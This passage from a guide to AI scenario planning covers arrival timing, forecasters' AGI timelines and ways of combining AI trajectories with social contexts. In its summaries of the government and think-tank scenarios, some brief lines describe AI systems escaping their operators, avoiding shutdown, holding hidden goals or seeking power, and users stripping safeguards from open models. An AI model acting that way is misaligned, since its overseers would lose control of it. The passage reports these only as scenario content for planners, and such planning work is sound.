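With the capability trajectories and context scenarios written, planners still have to decide when the two meet, and "when" can mean four different things.

### Four meanings of timing

| Meaning | What it measures | In the university example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | The year in which a system first reaches a stated level | A program can propose good joint projects in 2028 |
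| Speed of change | The time it takes to get from one level to the next | It goes from proposing projects to running them in one year, or in ten |
| Order of events | What has already happened by the time it arrives | The government has cut research budgets, or has yet to |
| Adoption lag | The time from arrival to wide use | Most departments start using it in 2035 |

Two scenarios can share any three of these and differ in the fourth. Suppose the program arrives in 2028 in both, and only the year of a national budget cut differs. If the cut comes in 2027, departments are already fighting over money when the program arrives, and they may read its list of shared topics as a list of departments to merge. If the cut comes in 2030, the departments have had two years of joint projects and may defend those projects together.

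The speed of AI progress matters most to people who have to respond to it. A ministry that needs two years to write a rule can keep up if AI takes ten years to go from assisting scientists to replacing them, but not if it takes one year.

When adoption lags far behind capability, society can change a great deal even if AI stops improving. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes AI scenarios, he thinks that even if AI stayed at today's capabilities, it would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years.

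### Short, medium and long term

Many planners instead divide the future into periods. Virmajoki and Laakkonen use three, and they assign each one kind of AI and one kind of society. The short term (0–5 years) pairs incremental AI improvements with small policy adjustments, the medium term (5–15 years) pairs possible breakthroughs with shifting social norms, and the long term (more than 15 years) pairs transformative AI with fundamental social change.

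A band such as "medium term" is counted from the present, so the dates it covers move forward every year. A breakthrough in 2031 was in the medium term when Virmajoki and Laakkonen wrote in October 2024. For someone reading their table in 2027, it is in the short term, where the table has only incremental improvements. The same arrival date is then matched with a different kind of AI.

The pairing also leaves out two futures that a planner would want to examine: twenty years of small improvements, and transformative AI within five years. The AI, the society and the date all change together from one row to the next, which the dual approach was supposed to prevent.

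The bands reflect the fact that the range of possible outcomes widens further into the future. Virmajoki and Laakkonen also warn that things can change quickly in the short term, and ask whether anyone who knew about the atomic bomb in 1943 could have foreseen the Cold War. A group can keep the widening range without tying each capability level to a time band by using calendar years and allowing every level in every year, with different probabilities.

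### The chance of arriving in a given context

Once arrival has a calendar year, a group can ask what the society will be like in that year. The chance that AI arrives in context c is

P(arrival in c) = Σₜ P(arrival in year t) × P(context c in year t, given arrival in year t)

For each year, the group multiplies the chance that AI arrives that year by the chance that the society is in context c if AI arrives then. It then adds the results for all the years.

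The words "given arrival in year t" are easy to omit, but without them the formula assumes that society has no influence on when the technology arrives. Yet the Second World War had a large influence on when the atomic bomb arrived.

In an invented example, a coin toss decides each year whether the leading AI countries are in rivalry or cooperation. If AI hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving that year is 20 percent under rivalry and 10 percent under cooperation. The chance of both rivalry and arrival is then 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the chance of both cooperation and arrival is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Whichever year AI arrives, the chance that it arrives under rivalry is 0.10 / 0.15, or two thirds, even though rivalry holds only half the time.

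Relations between countries don't change at random each year, though. Suppose that a single coin toss decides whether they are rivalrous for all five years. By the second year, AI has already arrived in a fifth of the rivalrous worlds, so the probability that relations are rivalrous and AI arrives that year is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. This probability falls by another fifth each year after that.

| Year | Arrives under rivalry | Arrives under cooperation | Share under rivalry |
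|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 4.5% | 64% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 4.1% | 61% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 3.6% | 58% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 56% |
| All five | 33.6% | 20.5% | 62% |

The last row can be calculated more quickly from the chance of arrival within five years, which is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672 under rivalry and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.410 under cooperation. Dividing the rivalry figure by the sum of the two gives 0.672 / (0.672 + 0.410), or about 0.62.

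The share of arrivals under rivalry falls over time because cooperative worlds make up a growing proportion of those where AI has not yet arrived. If the contexts stayed fixed for longer, an arrival from the seventh year on would be slightly more likely to occur under cooperation. Over ten years, 58 percent of arrivals would occur under rivalry. That share approaches 50 percent if the contexts never change, since AI eventually arrives in both.

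A group that gives rivalry and cooperation equal weight at every date would therefore prepare too little for rivalry in its early-arrival scenarios. The size of the shortfall depends on how much rivalry raises the yearly chance of arrival. The doubling used here is invented, but forecasters could help replace it with a real estimate. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend asking forecasters how their dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

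### Arrival before or after other changes

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, proposes "nearcasting" as a way to start work without settling when transformative AI will arrive. It means answering strategic questions about the technology by assuming it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Once he has an answer, he asks how it would change if the assumption were wrong. Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) range from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, and he thinks people can make more progress by discussing a situation they can picture.

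In the formula, nearcasting gives today's society a probability of 1 whatever the arrival year, which is a good approximation for 2027 but a poor one for 2040. Karnofsky mentions as a bonus that transformative AI might actually come "extremely soon", by which he means within ten years. Many forecasts have since moved well inside that range, so his assumption looks safer than when he made it.

Even if a given level of AI arrives early, less advanced AI could already have changed the world by then. *The first type of transformative AI?*, from the research group Forethought, contrasts two scenarios. In a "silent intelligence explosion", artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives while governments and other institutions are much as they are now. In a "turbocharged economy", AI becomes a far bigger social and political issue before AGI arrives, and governments may be struggling to keep up with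 industry. Forethought thinks a silent intelligence explosion makes it especially important to prepare to automate safety research, while preparation for many other changes can wait until superintelligent AI can help. Nearcasting suits planning for a silent intelligence explosion, but it would mislead a government in a turbocharged economy.

In *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (2007), Frank Geels and Johan Schot, who study how societies move from one technology to another, made the order of events part of a general theory. They argue that when outside pressure, such as a war or a change in public attitudes, hits an established way of doing things, what happens next depends largely on whether a new technology is ready by then.

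| When the pressure comes | What tends to follow | Their historical case |
|---|---|---|
| The new technology is ready | It replaces the old one | British shipping moves from sail to steam |
| It isn't ready, and the pressure is moderate | Established organisations change course and survive | Dutch cities replace cesspools with sewers |
| It isn't ready, and the pressure is sudden and heavy | The old system breaks down and several replacements compete until one wins | American transport moves from horse-drawn carriages to cars |

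Their two criteria are timing and whether the new technology competes with the old system or fits into it. In another pathway, organisations adopt new components to solve small problems and eventually rearrange the whole system around them, as American factories did on the way to mass production.

Geels and Schot also have a demanding definition of "ready". Their signs include a settled design, powerful backers, improving price and performance, and a market share above about 5 percent. Market share measures adoption, so a technology could reach its arrival date years before they would call it ready. Readiness is also easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. In their theory, the pressure comes from outside, whereas AI could help cause the recession or the public anger that then decides its future.

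### *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo belongs to, has published two long scenarios with a year in the title. The two years are thirteen years apart, but that doesn't necessarily mean the group has pushed its forecast back by that much.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would happen, with 2027 as their modal (single most likely) year for AGI. They wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises.

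The later scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks). They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and hold back superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to do this, but it predicts that the effects it describes would follow if they did. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have come in 2030, according to the group's announcement. By the scenario's own estimate, the agreement therefore delays superintelligence by ten years, and the rest of the gap between the titles has other causes.

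*AI 2040* also separates when the technology arrives from how fast it develops. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026). Change in the scenario is still rapid. Rodriguez and Cox list GDP growth of about 85 percent by 2032–33, AI at the level of top experts in the mid-2030s, and only 8 percent of Americans with jobs by 2036–37. In this scenario, a labour ministry that planned around the arrival of superintelligence would act years too late.

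A reader who commented on the announcement objected that the scenario seems to need leaders who accept by 2028 that AI policy and relations with China are one problem, and that it ignores the possibility of a US government takeover of the AI companies. This matters for timing because 2040 is a sensible arrival date only in a society where an agreement to hold AI back is possible. A group that used that date in a scenario with hostile states and weak governments would have to explain who was holding AI back.

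### How the group's dates moved

The most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the median, the date by which it has a 50 percent chance of happening. In the example with a yearly coin toss, if AI hasn't arrived yet, it has a 15 percent chance of arriving each year. The first year is the most likely, but the median falls in the fifth.

Several newspaper articles in early 2026 exaggerated the delay in the forecasts by comparing the old modal year with newer medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The scenario had made this mistake easy because it kept the 2027 date even though Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. The group kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change".

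The medians have moved a lot in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. His colleague Eli Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035. A new model the group released in December 2025 contributed to the later dates. According to the AI Futures Project, it put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

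The dates moved earlier again during 2026. The table gives the two men's median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The figures come from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026).

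| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The ranges around these medians are very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

In November the group changed its mind more sharply. METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up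 by November below 4 percent. The assumption that had helped push their dates back in 2025 was too cautious.

All the co-authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. As recently as August, Lifland expected the automated coder, an easier milestone, in 2030. The co-authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Much of the evidence concerns one company, so the agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. But their earlier forecasts had predicted dates that were too late, and the new evidence is about the actual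 pace of research, which is a better basis for a forecast than extrapolating from coding tests.

*AI 2027* can also serve as a baseline for measuring actual AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent, and by November the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

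All the recent dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains. Earlier documents had implied the opposite, and the forecasters had differed in which assumption they made. In the rivalry example, such a forecast corresponds to the 20 percent figure. If a group used it for every context, its dates for the cooperation scenario would wrongly assume no cooperation.

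### What larger panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

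The institute then asked in what year this would happen, if it did. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. To use the experts' forecasts in the arrival formula, a planner has to multiply each probability by the 80 percent chance that it happens at all. That gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. The conversion is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

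An older survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gives similar dates. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption, so planners shouldn't use the 69-year gap as an estimate of how long adoption takes, even though Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to economic deployment. People seem to have answered differently because one question was about tasks and the other about occupations.

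The panel's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about one in five, while the AI Futures Project gives about even odds to a more demanding milestone before 2028. Part of this large difference comes from the questions. The panel's date also includes the time it takes most panellists to agree that AGI has arrived, and nobody asked them to assume that governments would not interfere.

The panel's forecasts have also been too slow on a question that can already be checked. In April, its experts expected the best AI system to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. A wider comparison covering 18 months, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and that experts had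 also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

The panel's dates are better used as the late end of the range than as the centre, because the errors over 18 months mostly went in the same direction and the panel answered before METR's November estimate. Those errors don't prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong by decades, since progress could still meet an obstacle.

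The university could reasonably work with three arrival dates for AGI as the panel defined it: 2028, 2033 and some time after its end year of 2037. Its own program for finding joint projects needs much less capability than AGI, so it would need earlier dates. The group should record the level of capability beside each date, along with whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down and the month the forecasters made it. Without the month, someone reading the file in 2028 could easily mistake a forecast from January 2026 for one from November, although their predicted arrival dates differ by years.

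## Combining trajectories, contexts and dates

Three capability trajectories, four societies and three arrival dates give the university 36 possible scenarios, far more than its leadership will read. A group can place each trajectory in each society by hand, arrange trajectories and societies in a matrix that many research teams share, or skip the separate sets and build a few scenarios directly from a longer list of factors. These methods differ in how much work they take and, more importantly, in what readers can compare afterwards.

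### Placing an AI path in a society

Virmajoki and Laakkonen call their method "injection". A group writes its AI scenarios and its context scenarios separately, using any methods it likes, and then places an AI scenario inside a context scenario. In one example, they imagine AI that tailors medical treatment to a patient's genes in a world that has agreed on strict rules for genetic data. The technology is unchanged, but its developers would presumably struggle to get the data it needs.

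Their fuller example is the software that groups research papers by subject. The table condenses what they expect in each combination.

| | No push for interdisciplinary work | A push for interdisciplinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced software | Few researchers use it and research hardly changes. Its suggestions may clash with the way departments work | Collaboration speeds up and new fields emerge. Researchers may trust its recommendations too much |
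| No advanced software | Departments become more closed and miss chances for breakthroughs | Collaboration grows slowly. Researchers look for partners in the old ways, and the university's goals may outrun its tools |

In the top row, the same program hardly matters in one university and speeds up collaboration in the other.

The table is a weak test of the method, though. Virmajoki and Laakkonen filled it in by reasoning, and their answers could hardly have been different, because a university that pushes for interdisciplinary work will almost by definition do more of it. A context less directly tied to the outcome, such as a shrinking research budget, might have led to results that surprised them. The table also includes only advanced software or none, and it has no dates.

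Their discussion of a real university is more informative. It moved internal money into research platforms that required several departments to take part, and this caused three kinds of conflict. Virmajoki and Laakkonen inject the software into each:

- Where departments compete harder for money, it could suggest how to divide the budget, but it couldn't make the budget bigger or remove the politics.
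- Where the boundaries between disciplines are loosening, it could propose teams with complementary skills. It might also overlook contributions that are hard to count, and so favour people who already have status.
- Where promotion depends on publishing in one's own discipline, it could find journals that accept mixed work, but the researcher's career problem would remain.

In all three scenarios, the software helps people find something but does not resolve the conflict of interest. This result is less obvious than anything in the table, and a university could test it with a pilot project. But the task and the context both differ between scenarios. Virmajoki and Laakkonen describe only three of the nine possible combinations of task and context, so it is unclear whether the software would be better at dividing money in a university whose boundaries are loosening.

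A group can avoid this by asking the same questions about every combination:

1. What is the society like in the year the AI arrives?
2. Who can get access to it, who gains from using it, and who can block it?
3. How widely do people use it, and how much do they let it decide?
4. What differs from the same society in the same years without it?
5. Who is better off and who is worse off?

The last question is included because, as Virmajoki and Laakkonen note, the same advance can look like growth to a technologist and like collapse to a worker who loses their job to it.

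Injection suits a single organisation with a specific decision to make, since a small group can do it in a few workshops without a computer model. But the results are hard for other groups to reuse because they will have written scenarios about different societies.

### The climate matrix

Climate researchers needed results that hundreds of teams could compare, so they fixed the sets of trajectories and contexts in advance. *Scenario matrix architecture* (van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues, 2014) describes a matrix whose columns are the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and whose rows are levels of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap in the climate system. The standard rows are 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, which makes twenty cells, and researchers can add rows in between.

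A team that studies harvests can stay in one row and compare how the same climate would affect a cooperative, well-educated world and one of poor, rival countries. Any difference in hunger then comes from the society. The team can also stay in one column to see how more or less warming would affect the same society, or what avoiding it would cost that society. The team fills only the cells it needs, and others can add to them later because everyone uses the same definitions.

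Few of the societies in the columns would reach the 2.6-watt row without trying to cut emissions, and the cost depends on how they do it. If one team assumes a single world carbon market and another assumes separate regional ones, their costs for the same cell aren't comparable. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) therefore add a third axis in *The concept of shared climate policy assumptions*. These assumptions record the goals of climate policy, the measures that governments use and the obstacles they meet. One illustrative set varies when countries start cooperating (early, midway through the period, late or never) and the size of the international fund for adapting to climate change.

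Researchers decide whether a policy belongs in the society or on this third axis by asking whether the society would have adopted it anyway. If a country requires some renewable electricity to reduce fuel imports, that rule belongs in the society, and only the tightening it adds because of the climate goes on the policy axis. Existing climate policies can form a minimal package of their own, since a baseline without them would differ from the real world. The same test would work for AI: a retraining scheme for the unemployed is part of the society, while extra places that a government funds because of AI are part of its AI policy.

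AI planners could also borrow the third axis to explain why capabilities advance slowly in a society that invests heavily in AI, just as low emissions need explaining in a society that loves cars. The slow progress could come from a technical limit or a treaty, which would leave that society in very different positions even if AI reached the same level.

Climate researchers used to name each scenario by both its social pathway and its level of climate forcing, as in "SSP1-2.6". The newest scenarios are named only for their emissions path, although social pathways still underlie them, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. With the shorter names, a reader who compares a high-emissions scenario with a low one may forget that the societies could differ too.

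The rows also go out of date. bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026) reports that modellers' warmest scenario now reaches 3.3°C by 2100, down from 4.6°C, because the old one assumed that coal use would grow and renewables would be expensive, and neither happened.

A matrix like this is worth building when many teams will work on the same question for years. Building one is far too much work for a single university, but a university can still use the technique of holding one side fixed.

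### AI, electricity and emissions

The 2026 preprint *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, which compares emissions with a no-AI baseline, applies a similar idea to AI and the climate. Its framework crosses the growth of AI with climate policy and AI policy. The researchers consulted 17 experts, five of them only in interviews, then put low, middle and high estimates of AI's effects into a model of the world's energy system.

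*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* also includes four narratives. The inputs listed in its supplement show that these nearly fill a two-by-two table.

| | Clean technology gets slightly cheaper | Clean technology gets much cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses little electricity | AI Flop | Climate-aligned AI |
| AI uses a lot | Climate-misaligned AI | AI Race |

"Little" means that AI's electricity use in 2040 equals 3.2 percent of the world's 2024 total, and "a lot" means 26.9 percent. Renewable energy becomes 1.7 percent cheaper on the left and 40 percent cheaper on the right.

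In the preprint, emissions to 2040 range from 1.4 percent below the baseline to 11 percent above it, depending on how much AI grows and what governments do.

In the table, climate-aligned and climate-misaligned AI differ in both electricity use and technology costs, so comparing them cannot show which matters more. AI Race and climate-misaligned AI are a better pair because they use the same amount of electricity, although other inputs differ. Fossil-fuel plants built to supply AI directly provide 45 percent of its power in the misaligned case and 10 percent in the race. AI also makes fossil-fuel extraction 11 percent more efficient in the misaligned case and 55 percent more efficient in the race, where this works against the gains from cleaner power.

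The emissions ranges depend heavily on the experts' estimates of electricity use. Their middle estimate for AI in 2030 is 1,395 terawatt-hours, about half of what the world's nuclear reactors generated in 2025.

### One set built from many factors

The Government Office for Science covers AI and society in a single set of scenarios. It scores the world of 2030 on six axes and turns five combinations of scores into stories.

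| Axis, from 1 to 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: from slowing progress to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Access: from a few companies and countries in control to many competitors and cheap AI for all | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security: from severe misuse and AI that evades control to AI that acts as intended | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
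| Adoption: from regular but restricted use to AI everywhere, with wide autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement: from AI that mostly helps workers to AI that mostly replaces them | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation: from rivalry and conflict to shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Each axis runs between the extremes that seem plausible for 2030. So people use AI widely even at a score of 1 on adoption, and some criminals still misuse it at a score of 5 on security.

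Slow Burn and Open Frontier are the most useful pair to compare, because AI can do almost the same things in both. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep up with attackers and job losses stay mostly among junior staff. In Open Frontier, AI systems run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and a few that have escaped their operators gather resources and avoid being shut down. Since AI capabilities barely differ, the difference in outcomes must come from the world around the AI. A likely cause is that companies in Open Frontier release powerful models for anyone to download, and users can easily remove the safeguards. Cuts to safety research can't explain the difference, because falling investment holds back that research in both scenarios.

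Comparing the two scenarios can't prove that, however, because their other five scores all differ. Open Frontier also has a conflict in East Asia and more cyberattacks by governments, so a security ministry couldn't conclude that restricting downloads would turn Open Frontier into Slow Burn.

Progress also slows for different reasons. In Slow Burn, developers reach the limits of computing power, current designs and specialised data, while in Open Frontier the conflict disrupts the supply of chips. The many-factor method has an advantage over injection here, because its writers can let the state of the world affect how capable AI becomes.

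Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy form another pair. In both, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly all of the market, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. The change also comes suddenly, from 2029. A labour ministry might want to know whether the market power, the speed or the loss of human involvement causes most of the damage, but it can't find out by comparing these two scenarios.

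In Take-Off, AI has acquired hidden goals and controls critical systems, and officials have dismissed warnings because they are racing China. The race therefore causes part of the danger in this story, but the set has no scenario with equally capable AI and good international cooperation to compare it with. *AI 2040* describes something closer to that world, although its AI reaches the level of top experts only in the mid-2030s.

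Someone who needs the missing comparison can make it by changing one score at a time. For example, a ministry could copy Take-Off, raise cooperation from 1 to 4, and mark every sentence that would have to change. The original and one variant for each of the six axes make seven scenarios. These would still miss effects that appear only when two things change together, as most of the university's gains did.

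The Government Office for Science also assumes that more capable AI generally leads to more adoption, because people find more uses for reliable systems and trust them more. It therefore scores adoption at 1 or 3 where capability is lowest and at 4 or 5 everywhere else. None of the scenarios has highly capable AI that few organisations use, though electric motors were in that position for decades. The office accepts that this could happen with AI if access is very limited or if laws, organisations and culture hinder adoption, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. A department that uses only these scenarios may prepare better for mass unemployment than for expensive systems that nobody has worked out how to use. A sixth scenario with capability at 3 and adoption at 1 would fill this gap.

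The five 2025 scenarios in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also combine many factors, and each has two endings. The scenarios vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop it. Nine yes-or-no factors underlie these two variables, including whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether the United States is less than a year ahead of China.

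CFG left quick uptake and job loss out of the nine because it regards them as consequences of the others, whereas the British set gives each its own axis. CFG's choice is closer to injection, where the group works out adoption for every combination. It also stops writers from choosing a level of adoption that the rest of the story can't support. But it makes adoption harder to vary, because someone who suspects that hospitals will adopt AI more slowly than the writers expect has no score to change.

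The two endings of CFG's "Plateau" scenario show how easily a comparison can go wrong. They are identical until 2027, when a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In "A bright winter", the run disappoints, AI shares fall, and the slower pace gives people time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival then releases a similar model for anyone to download, a research group breaks its safeguards, and hackers use it against shops and local governments.

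CFG presents the second ending as a question about what happens if open systems spiral out of control. But AI is also more capable in that ending, so a reader can't tell how much of the mayhem comes from openness. A better test would let the training run succeed in both endings and have the rival keep its model private in one of them. The British pair makes a better comparison because its descriptions of capability match.

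A single set of scenarios built from many factors suits a government that wants a few stories for all its departments. Five stories are few enough that people will read them, and each can include links between factors that a table would leave out. Departments that want to know what causes what will need to add variants.

### When AI changes the society it enters

Suppose a group describes how a society develops up to 2037, then adds an AI system that arrives in 2028. If it adds the system only once, without updating the later years, the society of 2037 will still have the unions, budgets and public opinion of a world where the system never arrived.

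The published scenarios contain many effects that run the other way. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents involving AI push governments to cooperate, so its cooperation score of 5 is partly a result of AI. A group that put AI into an already cooperative world would miss this effect. Society can also redirect the technology. Virmajoki and Laakkonen suggest that fights over research money might lead developers to build AI for navigating academic politics. They write that AI and universities may "co-evolve", but their method has no step for including this. Kriegler and colleagues face the same problem with climate change, because severe warming could alter a society so much that researchers would have to modify its pathway.

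CFG goes further, because events in its stories change the pace of AI development. In "Hot War", an invasion of Taiwan slows the growth of computing power for training, and in "Loss of Control", power-seeking AI systems speed it up in 2031 and 2032.

A group can include such effects by repeating the injection at intervals:

1. Place the AI of the arrival year in the society of that year, and work out who uses it and what follows.
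2. Go through the society's variables, such as public trust or the ownership of computing centres, and change any that the AI would have altered by the next date.
3. Check whether the changed society would speed AI up or slow it down, and adjust the rest of the capability trajectory.
4. Place the next stage of the AI in the changed society.
5. Repeat until the end year, and keep an untouched copy of the original society for comparison.

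The university's invented figures show how much this can matter. The program adds 2 joint projects a year where departments stay apart and 30 where they share money and staff. If a share s of the departments is open to joint work, the program adds roughly 2 + 28s projects a year. In this example, 10 percent are open when the program arrives in 2028, and that share would stay the same without it. The group reviews the results every three years and assumes that each extra project in the latest year makes another 2 percent of departments open to joint work by the next review.

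| Year | Departments open to joint work | Extra projects, repeated injection | Extra projects, single injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 2031 | 20% | 7 | 5 |
| 2034 | 35% | 12 | 5 |
| 2037 | 58% | 18 | 5 |

The effect could also run in reverse. If each extra project makes another 2 percent of departments close their doors, perhaps because they fear a merger, almost none are open by 2031 and the program adds only 2 projects a year after that. A single injection gives 5 extra projects in 2037, while repeated injection gives 18 or 2, depending on how departments react. It would make sense for the university to find out how they react before spending more on the software.

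Each repeat of the injection adds another guess, so uncertainty accumulates as it does in a long counterfactual. The societies also become hard to compare. After two rounds, a society that received fast AI may have little in common with the same society given slow AI, so the group needs the untouched copy. The group can save effort by checking whether a changed society now resembles another one in the set. For instance, if a few firms have bought up the computing centres in the university's "Open" society and public trust has collapsed, the group might continue with "Divided" instead of writing a fifth society.

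The interval between dates should be shorter than the time it takes for something important to change. Three years may be short enough for a university whose departments decide and reorganise slowly. CFG wrote its scenarios year by year because AI was moving so fast, and in the fastest trajectories even a year may be too long.

### Adding the arrival date

In the university example, the program's arrival date seems not to matter with a single injection. The program adds 5 projects in 2037 whether it arrived in 2028 or 2034. With repeated injection, the date affects the result because an earlier program has had more time to change the departments.

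| Program arrives | Extra projects in 2037 |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 18 |
| 2031 | 12 |
| 2034 | 7 |

Dates also matter when a society changes for reasons other than AI, such as an election or a budget cut. A group that injects AI only once can still capture these changes if it describes each society year by year and starts from the right year.

The published sets show little about the effect of timing. In the British scenarios, the more capable AI arrives in 2029 or by 2030, so a reader can't see what an earlier or later arrival would change. That comparison requires scenarios in which the same level of AI reaches the same society at different dates, and changing the end year wouldn't provide it.

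To change a date, the group moves the whole capability trajectory earlier or later and gives a reason that fits the society. For example, a technical problem could delay AI in almost any society, but a treaty could not delay it in a world where governments are hostile to each other.

The university doesn't have to write all 36 stories. It can start with twelve, placing each of its three trajectories in each of its four societies at the middle date. For each story, it then asks whether an earlier or later arrival would move the AI to the other side of an important event, such as a change of government, or give the society noticeably more time to react. It writes a variant if so, and otherwise a sentence saying that the date makes no such difference is enough. It will probably end up with a handful of variants.

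## Removing combinations that contradict themselves

The university can check its 36 combinations one at a time, but with many more factors there would be too many to check this way. If n factors have k possible states each, there are kⁿ combinations but only n(n − 1)/2 × k² pairs of states from different factors, so checking pairs takes far less work.

| Factors | States of each | Combinations | Pairs of states |
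|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 9 | 2 | 512 | 144 |
| 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 |
| 15 | 3 | 14,348,907 | 945 |

If two states cannot occur together, the group can delete every combination that contains both. With five two-state factors, one such pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, or 25 percent, and four pairs can cut the total to 13. With six five-state factors, one pair removes only 4 percent, so a mistaken deletion does more damage in a small exercise.

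### Morphological analysis in the first British set

Morphological analysis means listing the possible states of each factor and striking out pairs that cannot coexist. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined it with workshops in 2023 to build its first set of AI scenarios. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team grouped 27 uncertainties into five and wrote two extreme outcomes for each. It then tested every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed "particularly implausible or incoherent", which left 13 of the 32 possible combinations. Experts voted on these to help the team choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. The writers then restored the intermediate levels between the extremes, which GO-Science shows as scores from 1 to 5.

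| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

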